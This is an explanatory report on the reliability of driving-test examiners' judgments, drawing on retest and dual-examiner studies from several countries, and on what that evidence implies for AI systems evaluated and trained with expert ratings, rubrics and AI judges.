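# How reliable expert judgments of competent behavior are: evidence from driving tests, and what it means for AI trained and tested on human ratings

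## How driving tests are scored and how human ratings guide AI

In a practical driving test, a trained examiner rides with a learner on public roads, records the learner's errors and decides whether the learner passes. The test is well suited to studying expert judgment because examiners have followed written rules for decades and the result is either pass or fail. Researchers have put two examiners in one car, tested the same learner twice, and compared test records with later crashes.

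Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use similar judgments. They ask physicians and other specialists to rate what AI systems produce, then use the ratings to compare and train the systems. They often treat an expert's rating as ground truth, the correct answer by which others are judged. Whether that is wise depends on how good expert ratings are. Driving examiners are a useful test case because their agencies have made a considerable effort to keep examiners' judgments uniform.

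### The British practical test

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the car test in Great Britain. *Car driving test*, a chapter of its instructions to examiners, says the test's purpose is to establish that candidates know the principles of safe driving and have practised them enough to show, at the time of the test, that they are competent, considerate and no danger to anyone. Examiners should not expect the road sense of an experienced driver.

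The test takes 38 to 40 minutes, including at least 30 minutes of driving. The candidate reads a number plate from 20 metres, answers a question about vehicle safety and then drives, completing one parking or reversing exercise and stopping a few times along the way. One candidate in seven, chosen at random, also has to make an emergency stop.

Under DVSA's *General technical matters*, a local manager lays out and approves a set of test routes, and the examiner normally chooses among them. Learners cannot look the routes up beforehand, according to *What happens during the test*, the government's page for candidates, and the test does not include motorways. The candidate follows a satnav or road signs instead of the examiner's directions for about 20 minutes, though since 24 November 2025 this "independent" part may fill the whole drive. DVSA explains in *Making adjustments to the driving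 test* (2025) that it made this change, and cut the number of stops from four to three, to bring the test closer to everyday driving. Routes can now reach more fast and risky roads.

The examiner records errors on a tablet under predefined headings. Baughan and Sexton reported 48 headings in *Driving Tests* (2001), a paper from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory. Junctions now have five: approach speed, observation, turning right, turning left and cutting corners. For each heading, DVSA describes what a good driver would do, and a fault is a departure from that description. Some departures are too small to record, such as turning the steering wheel while the car is stationary. The rest fall into three grades, which DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking* illustrates with a car pulling out of a junction.

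| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving fault | Falls short of safe and competent driving, but nobody's safety suffers | The candidate looks, misjudges the distance of an approaching vehicle and makes it slow down |
| Serious fault | Potentially dangerous, or a breach of the law | The candidate pulls out without looking properly, unaware of anyone who might be there |
| Dangerous fault | Actual danger to people or property | The candidate pulls out without looking properly, badly misjudges an approaching vehicle, and the examiner has to act to avoid a collision |

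*Driving test faults and your result*, another government page for learners, gives the current pass mark. A candidate must make no more than 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous faults. Serious and dangerous faults are disqualifying errors because a single one fails the candidate, however few faults they make in total.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the examiner marks a mistake as a driving fault or a serious one, and the difference can be small. Suppose a candidate starts to cross to the right-hand side of the road and misjudges the speed of an approaching car. This is a driving fault if nobody was endangered but a serious one if the other driver had to brake heavily, so the grade depends on the other car as well as the candidate.

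In such cases, DVSA advises examiners to ask whether the fault alone would justify a fail if the rest of the drive had been perfect. They should also ask whether they could defend failing the candidate for this fault if it were the sixteenth driving fault. If they couldn't, the fault is too slight to record, even if it is the first of the test. Examiners should wait until an event is over before marking it, and they must not mark one error twice. Repeated driving faults can together become a serious fault, for example when a candidate habitually neglects the mirrors.

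Written rules do not settle every marking decision, and DVSA describes assessment as a practical skill that examiners learn through training. The Chief Driving Examiner sets a single standard for the whole country, and a supervisor may sit in on a test to watch the examiner. The Driving Standards Agency (DSA), which ran the test before DVSA, put new examiners through a four-week course in which trainers acted out faults of every grade and discussed how to mark them. A test result is final even if the candidate proves that the examiner broke the law, though the candidate may then get a refund or a free retest.

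Research from around 2001 studied a marking scheme much like the present one. The limit on driving faults dates from May 1999, and DVSA did not change how faults are assessed when it rewrote its guidance for examiners who use tablets.

### How expert ratings enter AI

Most of the AI systems in this report are large language models, programs that produce text in response to a prompt. Expert ratings affect them at several points. The simplest is the answer key of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare systems. The answer to a sum can be calculated, but somebody has to decide what a good answer to a question about a patient's symptoms looks like. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes the common practice of having experts label some of the examples and treating these "gold labels" as the truth. It also points out that nobody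 would need the labels if the truth were available for every example. Developers tend to rely on expert ratings where they have little else to check them against.

Developers also use human ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each one, and adjusts so that answers with high rewards become more likely. In one established method of setting the reward, people see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. After many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. Its output then serves as the reward throughout training, in place of ratings from people. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that each choice combines every consideration into one comparison, so nobody can tell from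 it which parts of an answer were right or wrong.

A rubric keeps the parts separate. A rubric is a written set of criteria and scoring rules, and DVSA's marking guide is one. In AI, a rubric often belongs to a single prompt, and each criterion carries a weight, positive for content that the answer should have and negative for content that it should not. An AI judge, a model that scores outputs in place of human raters, decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. In the version that *EvoRubrics* (2026) sets out, the score is

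score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

In an invented example, a rubric for answers to a question about a child with a high fever awards 5 points for listing the warning signs that call for urgent care and 3 for sound advice about fluids, and deducts 4 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that does all three scores 4 of a possible 8 points, or 0.5. In a weighted sum like this, good content can make up for a dangerous sentence unless the rubric's author prevents it. In the British driving test, by contrast, one dangerous fault fails the candidate, however good the rest of the drive was. Two raters who agree on every criterion can therefore reach different verdicts if their scoring rules differ.

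Weighted sums also count one quality of an answer several times if several criteria overlap. DVSA's ban on double marking guards against the same problem in driving tests. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper from Meta, lists redundant criteria among the common defects of rubrics, along with gaps in coverage.

The same score can serve as a benchmark result or as a reward. One experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. Four fifths of the prompts were used for training and the rest for validation. One of Google's Gemini models acted as judge, and its scores were the reward for a smaller model. The judge's fees for fifty rounds of training were about $12. This low price largely explains why developers use AI judges, since most of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed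 could not use human experts regularly because of the cost and time involved.

AI judges also need checking, and expert ratings again serve as the standard. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published for testing language models, comes with a file of 29,511 AI answers and 60,896 grades that physicians gave them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google shows above its search results, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 rubric criteria to 3,474 summaries. To check GPT-4.1's judgments, the researchers drew 3,000 rows from the HealthBench file and compared its verdicts with every physician's grade. They measured agreement separately for "met" and "not met" and averaged the two, so that a judge could not do well by always giving the more common verdict.

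Human experts are sometimes less directly involved in the ratings used to train AI. Xie and colleagues trained a small, cheap judge model on verdicts from a larger model, GPT-4o, and people then audited 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts. The small judge supplied the reward for a third model. Xie and colleagues call GPT-4o's verdicts a working reference, not human ground truth, but the arrangement shows how far removed a rating can be from a person who could defend it.

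### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes two qualities that a measurement can lack, reliability and validity. Reliability means that repeating the measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale is reliable if someone who steps on it three times in a minute gets the same reading each time. Validity means that the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. A spelling test is a poor measure of how well a pupil can write a story, even if every teacher in the school would give it the same mark.

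The spelling test shows why reliability does not guarantee validity, a point Harvey and colleagues make about AI data. Raters may agree because they all misread the concept in the same way or follow the same unclear instruction. Agreement is a popular sign of quality partly because it is easy to calculate, with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) separates two aspects of validity that matter for driving. Content validity is how well a test covers what it is meant to assess. The British test leaves out motorways, so it samples only part of what a licence allows, and the changes of November 2025 were in effect an attempt to widen the sample. Criterion validity is how well the score relates to something outside the test. It is usually called predictive validity when that something lies in the future, such as a crash in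 the first year of driving. Similarly, the criteria in a medical rubric should cover what matters in the answer, and a high score should go with advice that helps patients.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) warns that evidence for a rubric's validity with human raters may not apply when an AI judge uses the same rubric.

### Three sources of inconsistency

A candidate might fail on Monday and pass on Thursday for several reasons. Monday's examiner may be harsher with everybody, a steady tendency that measurement specialists call severity, or the two examiners might disagree about Monday's drive in particular. One route may include a difficult roundabout and the other a quiet estate. Even on the same route, traffic differs from day to day, and failing to look at a junction has different consequences when a car is coming. The candidate may also have driven worse on Monday.

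Researchers separate these sources by holding some of them fixed. If two examiners score one drive from the same car, the route and the driving are identical, so any difference in scores comes from the examiners. This comparison measures inter-examiner agreement. Having one examiner score the same driver on two routes measures interroute reliability, which reflects both the roads and the driver's own variation. Net reliability is how consistent the scores remain when both the examiner and the route change. Test-retest reliability, the broadest measure, is how closely the results match when the same person takes the test again, and it is the one the Monday candidate cares about. A high figure for one of these measures is weak evidence of a high figure for the others. For example, two examiners can agree perfectly about a drive that was unlike the candidate's usual driving.

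Educational testing has a formal method for such problems, generalizability theory, which divides the spread in scores among its sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to essays that human and AI raters scored. The sources are the person (p), the task (t), the rater (r) and their combinations:

total variance = p + t + r + pt + pr + tr + ptr.

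In a driving test, p is the real difference in skill between candidates, which the test is meant to measure, and pt reflects uneven performance across tasks, such as when a learner copes well in town but badly on fast roads. The formula has no separate term for a person's good and bad days. If everyone performs each task once, a bad day looks like low ability or like a weakness at that task. Researchers can distinguish a bad day from either one only if people repeat the tasks, which is why retests matter so much in the driving research.

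AI evaluation has the same three sources of variation, which are just as easy to confuse: the rater, the selection of prompts, and the system itself, which may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. *Autorubric* tested whether its trained model's gains depended on the particular judge by generating new answers and having a different judge grade them. As the paper acknowledges, this changed the answers and the judge at once, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the judge. A driving agency would face the same difficulty if it assessed its examiners by retesting candidates with a different examiner.

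British driving examiners share one rubric, train for the job and work under supervision, yet even they may be consistent only in some respects. What a developer can assume about expert ratings used as targets for AI depends on whether raters agree, whether one session represents the person or system, whether scores track real outcomes, and what happens when someone optimizes for the score. Learner drivers also optimize for the score, so DVSA requires examiners to avoid any recognizable pattern in when they ask for an emergency stop, and it keeps the exercise in the test so that instructors continue to teach it. Reinforcement learning puts a model under much stronger pressure to optimize for the score, because training repeatedly adjusts the model toward a higher one.

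## Do two examiners agree about the same drive?

To measure how closely examiners agree, two of them ride in the same car and mark the same drive without conferring. One sits in front and the other in the back, so they do not see quite the same things.

### Four measures of agreement

Researchers use four statistics to compare two examiners' scores, and a test can look reliable on one and unreliable on another. In an invented example, two examiners ride with the same six candidates and count driving faults under British rules, which set a limit of 15. Examiner B marks five more faults than Examiner A for every candidate.

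| Candidate | A's count | B's count | A's verdict | B's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 12 | 17 | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | Pass | Fail |
| 6 | 17 | 22 | Fail | Fail |

Percent agreement is the share of candidates who get the same verdict from both examiners, here four out of six, or 67%. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement happens by chance. Two examiners who each passed 90% of candidates at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

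Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and pₑ is the proportion expected if each examiner kept the same pass rate but their verdicts were unrelated. Examiner A passes five sixths of the candidates and Examiner B passes half, so pₑ is (5/6 × 1/2) + (1/6 × 1/2) = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.67 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or about 0.33, which means the examiners achieved about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

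Correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. In the example it is exactly 1, because B's count is always A's plus five. Correlation ignores any constant difference between two examiners, so it cannot measure the difference in severity that leads B to fail three times as many candidates as A.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can include severity. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between candidates:

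ICC = candidate variance ÷ (candidate variance + examiner variance + leftover variance)

In the example, the candidate variance is 22.3, the examiner variance is 12.5 and the residual variance is 0, so the ICC is 22.3 / (22.3 + 12.5) = 0.64. Another version of the ICC leaves out the examiner variance and would be 1 here, so readers need to know which version a researcher used.

### California's ordinary road test

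*The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project* (Shumaker, 1994) reports what happened when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) put pairs of examiners in cars in the early 1990s to get a baseline for a redesigned road test. In the test then in use, the examiner subtracted points from 100 for errors made throughout the drive, and a candidate who lost more than 30 points failed. Dangerous maneuvers, near accidents and striking an object were disqualifying errors, which ended the test at once.

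Shumaker's team picked six offices whose results were close to the average of a larger group of 30, and each office manager chose two examiners. One sat in front and decided the result, while the other sat in the back and scored only for the study. Every candidate drove two routes in a row, so each complete record had four score sheets. The reliability analysis covered 284 drivers.

The two examiners' scores for the same drive had an average correlation of .69, which means that one examiner's scores accounted for a little under half of the variance in the other's. The correlation ranged from .52 in Fullerton to .80 in Westminster, and the differences between offices were too large to be due to chance. On one of Fullerton's two routes, it was only .38. Scores were spread about as widely in Fullerton as in Westminster, so the gap can't be explained by Fullerton's candidates being closer in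 ability, which would tend to lower the correlation.

The correlation for pass or fail was lower still, at .55. Some drop was to be expected, because examiners whose scores differ by only a few points can reach opposite verdicts, while large differences on the same side of the pass mark count as agreement. Shumaker suspected that the figure was too low because the analysis left out disqualified drivers, who had no total score. She thought disqualifying errors should be the easiest for examiners to agree on.

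The omission could also have made agreement look better than it was. Shumaker reports that front-seat examiners sometimes gave a passing score to drivers whom the back-seat examiner would have disqualified. These disagreements, the most serious possible, dropped out of the analysis along with the clear cases. Disqualifications made up half of all failing score sheets, so agreement about them matters as much as agreement about points. They accounted for 83% of failures in Fullerton but 27% in San Jose.

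Shumaker also checked whether some examiners were harsher than others, which a correlation cannot show. Within each office, the examiners' fail rates differed by 1 to 11 percentage points, and the differences were not statistically significant even when she combined all six offices. With so few examiners, this is weak evidence that they shared a standard. Average scores did differ significantly between offices, but the candidates may have differed too.

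The failure rates showed more clearly that examiners' severity can change. The six offices failed 32% of candidates before the project, but during it front-seat examiners failed 44% on the first drive. Shumaker thought part of the rise might be because the examiners had just taken a one-day refresher course and knew that their offices were part of a special project. She warned that the same circumstances might have improved the reliability figures. Everyday agreement could therefore have been lower than .69.

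Other American road tests had produced similar or higher correlations between examiners, as Shumaker's review of earlier work shows.

| Test | Correlation between examiners | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Driver Performance Measure, 1975 | Above .90 | 45 to 60 minutes; pooled scores |
| California's ordinary test, 1978 | .69 | The standard test of the time |
| California's longer test, 1978 | .75 | .78 with parallel parking added |
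| Variant of the Michigan test, 1979 | .74 | 41 behaviors, scored along the whole route |
| ADOPT, Oklahoma, 1981 | .84 | Ten minutes; 51 behaviors |

The highest figure, Michigan's, is also the least comparable. Shumaker points out that pooling the scores of two raters and three routes inflated the study's reliabilities, as did a statistical adjustment for the length of the routes. Averaging raises reliability because the quirks of individual raters partly cancel out. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, predicts by how much. If r is the correlation between single raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

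k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If one examiner's scores have a reliability of .69, as in California, the average of two examiners' scores would have a reliability of about .82, even though neither examiner would be more reliable individually. A candidate tested by one examiner still gets a score that is only as reliable as one examiner's. Likewise, if only one physician grades an AI answer, the grade is only as reliable as one physician's, even if the published reliability describes the average of a panel.

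Ratz's 1978 evaluation in California and Shumaker's study, some fifteen years apart, found the same moderate level of agreement on an ordinary road test, to two decimal places. Examiners agreed more on Oklahoma's ADOPT, which took ten minutes, though they agreed less on driving practices (.74) than on skills (.83).

### Split verdicts in Norway and Sweden

A Norwegian experiment shows what moderate agreement means for candidates. In autumn 2002, the public roads administration brought 90 candidates from Oslo, Fredrikstad and two smaller towns to Moss, where they all took the test on the same route. Twelve examiners from the candidates' home areas worked in changing pairs, and the examiner in the front seat decided the result. Bjørnskau (2003) analyzed their score sheets in *Stryk eller stå* ("Fail or Pass").

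| | Back-seat examiner passes | Back-seat examiner fails |
|---|---|---|
| Front-seat examiner passes | 42 | 14 |
| Front-seat examiner fails | 11 | 23 |

The examiners disagreed about 25 of the 90 candidates, or 28%. They agreed on the other 72%, but their pass rates alone would have produced 52% agreement by chance, so kappa was only .42. An agency that monitored only pass rates would have seen nothing wrong, because front-seat examiners passed 56 candidates and back-seat examiners passed 53.

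Bjørnskau also compared the two examiners' error scores for the same drive. A minor error added 1 point, a larger one 2 and a serious one 5, and each instance of especially good driving took 1 point off. The correlation between the two examiners' scores was .62. Their scores differed by almost 10 points on average, the equivalent of ten minor errors or two serious ones, and the largest gap was 39. Bjørnskau concluded that the test, as Norway then ran it, was not reliable enough.

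His claim that characteristics of the examiner, and not the candidate's performance, decided more than one test in four goes a little too far. The choice of examiner did decide the result in those tests, but many of the candidates may have been borderline, where a slight difference in judgment is enough to change the result. He also found no examiner characteristic that explained the disagreements.

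According to the English abstract of Bjørnskau's report, the examiners' gender and experience seemed to be the most important explanations for their differences, but the detailed results support this only weakly. Female examiners recorded an average of 25.5 weighted error points per candidate, and male examiners 22. Examiners with more years in the job recorded fewer errors, and the men had twice as much experience as the women (ten years against five). Neither gender nor experience was clearly related to verdicts. Men passed 62.5% of the candidates they assessed and women 56.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bjørnskau also tested whether the size of the gap between two examiners depended on their having the same gender or test station, or on the candidate's age, home area or national background, and found no significant effects.

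Male candidates passed more often with male examiners (68%) than with female examiners (52%), while female candidates did slightly better with women. The difference for male candidates narrowly missed statistical significance, and with only twelve examiners, a few of them could have produced it. Bjørnskau guessed that experienced examiners, mostly men, might accept driving closer to what is normal in traffic, while newer ones applied the rules more strictly, and he left this for later research to test.

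Whether two examiners seem to agree can depend on whether a researcher compares their error points or their verdicts. One examiner averaged about 30 error points per candidate and another about 17, yet each passed 8 of the 15 candidates they assessed. They saw mostly different candidates, so part of the gap may be luck, but Bjørnskau thought personal style could explain it. In his view, experienced examiners rely less on ticking the form and more on an overall judgment. If he is right, an AI model trained on the two examiners' error points would learn two standards, although their pass rates suggest only one.

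In a later evaluation, Aasvik and Uhlving surveyed 77 Norwegian examiners and found that they were well pleased with their training in making overall, discretionary assessments. This is evidence that examiners feel confident making such judgments, but it doesn't show whether they agree with each other.

Agreement was much higher in Sweden. After the Swedish National Audit Office questioned whether driving tests were consistent, Alger, Henriksson and Sundström had a second rater assess 535 tests for *Likvärdigheten i körprovet* ("Equivalence in the Driving Test", 2009). The two raters gave the same verdict in 93% of them. The researchers found few systematic patterns in the disagreements, and none they considered a problem for consistency.

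The pass rate affects how impressive 93% agreement is. Kappa would be .86 if both raters passed half of the candidates and .61 if both passed 90%. Both values are well above Norway's .42, so the choice of statistic does not fully explain the difference between the countries.

The settings may explain part of the difference between the Norwegian and Swedish results. In Norway, 72 of the 90 pairs came from different test stations, and nobody was working on a home route. Pairs from the same station agreed slightly more often than mixed pairs (78% against 71%), but the difference was not significant. In Sweden, the second raters were supervisors who also graded the ordinary examiners' work. An examiner whose supervisor is in the back seat has good reason to follow the official standard, much as the California examiners may have become stricter once researchers were watching. The Swedish result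 may therefore show how well examiners can agree when their own work is being graded, rather than how well they agree on an ordinary day.

### Lenient examiners at driving schools

The examiners in these studies all worked for a public authority and had nothing to gain from a pass. But in the late 1990s, California let selected driving schools test teenage applicants, including their own students. Masten (1998), in *Evaluation of the Delegated Drive Test Pilot Program*, compared the schools' examiners with the DMV's. Both used the same test and score sheet.

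The schools failed 7.4% of applicants at their first attempt, and the DMV failed 16.8%. Nearly all of the gap came from disqualifying errors rather than small deductions: 6.5% of the schools' applicants and 15.4% of the DMV's failed because of a disqualifying error. The examiners seem to have differed in how readily they called an error disqualifying. British examiners make the same kind of decision when they classify a mistake as a driving fault or a serious fault.

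After the schools tested applicants, the program also sent a sample of them to the DMV for a second test. Masten could identify 214 of the people in that sample.

| | DMV passes | DMV fails |
|---|---|---|
| School passes | 169 | 33 |
| School fails | 9 | 3 |

The driving schools and the DMV reached the same verdict on 80% of applicants, a higher figure than in Norway, but chance alone would have produced 79% because the schools passed so many people. Kappa, calculated from the table, is about .04, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. Among applicants the schools had passed, 16% failed at the DMV, about the DMV's normal fail rate for first attempts, so a pass from a driving school apparently did almost nothing to predict the DMV's verdict.

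These figures reflect differences between drives as well as between examiners, because the DMV assessed a second drive. The kappa is also imprecise, because the school failed only 12 applicants in the sample. But random variation between drives should change results in both directions, and 33 applicants went from pass to fail while only 9 went from fail to pass. Any extra practice between the tests should have shifted results toward passing.

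Masten also cautioned that applicants were not randomly assigned to a school test, that many offices kept poor records, and that the DMV's fail rate came from only 2,800 of its 20,704 applicants in the study. He still thought bias alone was very unlikely to explain differences this large, and concluded that the schools' examiners were far more lenient and followed the scoring criteria less strictly.

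The schools had an obvious motive to pass students, since they could sell lessons and a test as a package and a student who failed would be a dissatisfied customer. The study cannot prove that money was the cause, because the schools' examiners may have had less training or supervision than the DMV's. But it does show that two groups of examiners can apply different standards even when they share a rubric. Companies that hire experts to rate AI systems should consider who gains from a high rating, particularly when the company that built a system pays for its evaluation.

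### Training raters to agree

Training is the usual remedy for disagreement. For *Development and Evaluation of an Observational Measure to Evaluate In-Car Performance*, Rudisill (1984) designed a route, a rating form and a 26-hour course for raters of driver education students in Michigan. The course combined lectures with practice in the car, scoring students who took no further part in the study. The raters then scored 30 new drivers.

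Overall scores correlated at .86 in one pair of raters and .83 in the other. Correlations for the components of the test, such as search, speed control and direction control, ranged from .49 to .83. Adding up the components can hide disagreement about each of them. Two raters might give a student the same total even though one marked her down for steering and the other for speed. This would matter little when deciding whether to grant a licence, but it would matter a great deal to a teacher, or to an AI developer who uses ratings on separate criteria to decide what a model should improve.

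Rudisill had no comparable group of untrained raters, so the study cannot show how much of the agreement came from the course. Its strength is that the raters agreed about drivers they had not seen in training, which is much harder than agreeing about a practice drive they have already discussed.

Jeghers, Monahan and Wersal (2022) studied three raters before and after training for new driver rehabilitation specialists, who assess people with medical conditions. The raters watched five people drive in a simulator and counted the drivers' errors. At first they recorded exactly the same total only 7 to 8% of the time. Yet the intraclass correlations (ICCs) for the same totals were between .62 and .88, which many researchers would call moderate to good.

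Both results can be true because two raters who count 21 and 23 errors for the same driver don't agree exactly but may still rank the drivers in nearly the same order. With only five drivers, the ICCs were also very uncertain, and some were not statistically significant. Agreement on particular types of error varied even more, from 15% to 100%. After training and working on a common strategy, the raters agreed completely on every aspect of the scoring.

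### Consensus and accuracy

Raters can reach 100% agreement in two ways. They may learn to notice errors they had missed and stop marking harmless behavior as errors, which makes their scores more accurate. Or they may adopt a common convention, perhaps that of the trainer or the most senior person in the room, whether or not it is right.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two examiners split on whether a candidate should pass, one of them must be wrong, provided there is a right answer. Examiners split 25 times in the Norwegian experiment, so at least 25 of the 180 verdicts (14%) were wrong. If every examiner had the same chance of error and their errors were independent, the share would be one in six. Shared training makes independence less plausible, since people who learned from the same teachers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. We can't put an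 upper limit on the share of wrong verdicts, because we can't tell how often both examiners were wrong about the same drive.

Specialists who assess older or ill drivers often ignore this uncertainty and treat the road test as the gold standard. In *Off-Road and On-Road Driving Assessments Methods, What Do They Say?*, Larsson and Falkmer compared the road test with a set of short paper-and-pencil tests for stroke patients, which Swedish clinics had also begun to use for other conditions. Of 120 patients at a driving assessment unit, 63 failed the road test. The paper tests matched the road test result in only 63% of cases, and the researchers advised against relying on the paper tests alone.

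Larsson and Falkmer also acknowledge weaknesses in the road test they used as their standard. An occupational therapist scored each drive on a form, but the verdict was based on an overall impression. They note that such verdicts are subjective and may depend on which form is used and whether the assessor is a therapist or a driving instructor. Unpredictable traffic can also make the test harder for some patients than for others. They think the road test is most likely the standard because there is no alternative. If the paper tests and the road test disagree about a patient, the comparison alone cannot show which is wrong. Developers who check an AI judge against physicians' grades have the same problem when the two disagree.

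The word "reliable" can also be misleading when only one person does the scoring. Groeger and Murphy, in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, had a nationally recognized assessor ride with 30 experienced drivers in Ireland, and described his assessments as reliable by standard statistical measures. Such measures can show that one assessor's marks are consistent with each other, but a study with one assessor cannot show whether another would have given the same marks.

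To find out whether trained raters have become more accurate, researchers need cases where they know the right answer without relying on the raters. Britain's course for new examiners provided some, because the trainers acted out faults of known grades. Simulators can help too. Groeger and Murphy's recorded speed, steering, road position and distance to other vehicles twenty times a second, so a researcher could check a rater's count of lane departures against the log. A log is less useful for judgments such as whether 40 km/h was too fast for a wet street with children on the pavement. Someone has to decide what a competent driver would have done, and examiners may agree on that just because the same person taught them.

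## Does the same driver get the same result twice?

Even when two examiners agree about one drive, the candidate may get a different result on another day. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to test the same people twice. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory did so at 20 test centres in November and December 1998. Baughan and Simpson published the first findings in *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test* (1999), and Baughan and Sexton later reported the main results.

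### The British retest

The researchers asked candidates who had already booked a test to take a second one free a few days later, and 366 took part. Each returned to the same test centre but had a different examiner. Candidates did not learn how they had done until they had finished both tests, and the second examiner did not know the first result. Passing either test earned a pass certificate, so candidates had good reason to try hard on both days.

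| | Passed second test | Failed second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 | 137 |
| Failed first test | 75 | 154 | 229 |
| Total | 155 | 211 | 366 |

Of the 366 candidates, 234 (64%) got the same result twice, 20% failed and then passed, and 16% passed and then failed. At these pass rates, chance alone would have produced 52% agreement, so kappa is only .25, compared with .42 for the Norwegian examiners who watched the same drive. *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement* (de Winter and Kovácsová, 2016) gives the same result as a correlation, also .25. With this many candidates, the true kappa probably lies between about .15 and .35, so sampling error can't account for the low figure.

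The first result helped somewhat to predict the second. Candidates who passed the first test had a 58% chance of passing the second, compared with 33% for those who failed. But a second attempt also gave candidates another chance to pass by luck. Because either pass counted, 58% of the volunteers earned a certificate, although only 37% had passed the first test.

### Candidates or examiners?

Baughan and Sexton attribute much of the inconsistency to the candidates. Learners tend to take the test when they can barely pass even at their best, so they may commit a serious fault in one test but not in the next. The researchers doubt that differences between examiners explain much, because British "check tests", with two examiners in the same car, show very high agreement on the outcome.

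They give no figure for the check tests, and the evidence from other countries is mixed. In Sweden, two raters gave the same verdict on 93% of drives. In Germany, *Revision zur optimierten Praktischen Fahrerlaubnisprüfung* ("Revision of the Optimised Practical Driving Test"; Sturzbecher, Luniak and Mörl, 2016) had examiners independently judge 15 practice tests and 40 real ones in traffic, and they agreed on every verdict. But 55 tests are too few to rule out disagreement on as many as one drive in twenty, and the examiners had just trained together on a new scoring form. In Norway, examiners disagreed on 28% of drives.

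If British examiners agreed as well as the Swedish ones, their disagreements would account for only a small part of the 36% of candidates whose results changed, but if they agreed only as well as the Norwegians, disagreement could explain most of it. British check tests may also make examiners look more reliable than they are, because the examiners know that a colleague is marking the same drive.

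*The reliability of driver performance* (Jones, 1978) provides more direct evidence that drivers change. Novices took a carefully constructed road test at the University of Southern California twice, two weeks apart, and their two sets of scores matched only modestly. Jones suspected that the novices had learned something in between. In a second study, drivers repeated the test after half an hour, and reliability was extremely high for both novices and experienced drivers. The test could evidently produce consistent scores. However, Jones also controlled the conditions tightly in the second study, so the shorter interval may explain only part of the higher reliability.

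Learning is a poor explanation for the British results. More candidates went from fail to pass (75) than from pass to fail (57), but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Learning also can't explain why those 57 failed a test they had passed a few days earlier.

de Winter and Kovácsová add that examiners' alertness and mood vary as well as candidates', and that the weather, like the route and the traffic, may change between tests. Much of what looks like inconsistent driving may therefore be the luck of the road. A candidate who neglects to look at every tenth junction has the same habit on both days, but gets a serious fault only if one of those junctions is on the route and the examiner notices.

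### How much inconsistency luck can produce

Baughan and Sexton use a simple mathematical model to show that even perfect examiners would often reverse a verdict. The model describes each candidate by one number, λ (lambda), the average number of failing errors the candidate would make per test over many tests. A failing error here is a serious or dangerous fault. Errors occur at random around that average, following a Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that happen independently at a steady rate. The probability of making exactly n errors in a test is

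P(n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ ÷ n!

A single failing error fails the candidate, so the probability of passing is the probability of making none, p = e^(−λ). Two tests give the same verdict if the candidate passes both or fails both:

probability of the same verdict = p² + (1 − p)²

In this model, a candidate who averages one failing error per test has an e^(−1), or 37%, chance of passing. The chance of getting the same verdict twice is 0.37² + 0.63², or about 53%, compared with 50% for two coin tosses to match. The verdicts vary this much even though the model assumes that examiners never miss an error and that the candidate's ability doesn't change.

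The table applies these formulas to a range of candidates. Its last column shows what would happen if candidates failed only on their second failing error. (Baughan and Sexton's published figures differ by up to three percentage points in a few places, apparently because of rounding or small slips.)

| Average failing errors per test | Chance of passing | Same verdict twice | Same verdict twice if two errors are needed to fail |
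|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 83% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 70% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 52% | 84% |
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 61% |
| 2 | 14% | 77% | 52% |
| 3 | 5% | 91% | 68% |
| 4 | 2% | 96% | 83% |
| 8 | Below 0.1% | Over 99% | 99% |

Clearly good and clearly bad drivers get stable results because luck rarely changes whether they pass. Someone who averages 0.1 failing errors per test will usually make none, and someone who averages four will almost always make at least one. Results are least stable for a candidate with an even chance of passing, which under the British rule means an average of about 0.7 failing errors. Allowing one failing error would shift this instability to weaker drivers, who average about 1.7, without removing it. It would also lower the standard, since a candidate who averages one failing error would then pass 74% of the time.

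The British result could arise from differences between candidates, even if examiners made no mistakes. Suppose that half the candidates average 0.45 failing errors per test and the other half 1.9. The model then predicts that 39% of tests end in a pass and that 64% of candidates get the same verdict twice, almost exactly what happened. But a more varied group of candidates with less consistent examiners could produce the same 64%, so the retest doesn't show whether the examiners were reliable.

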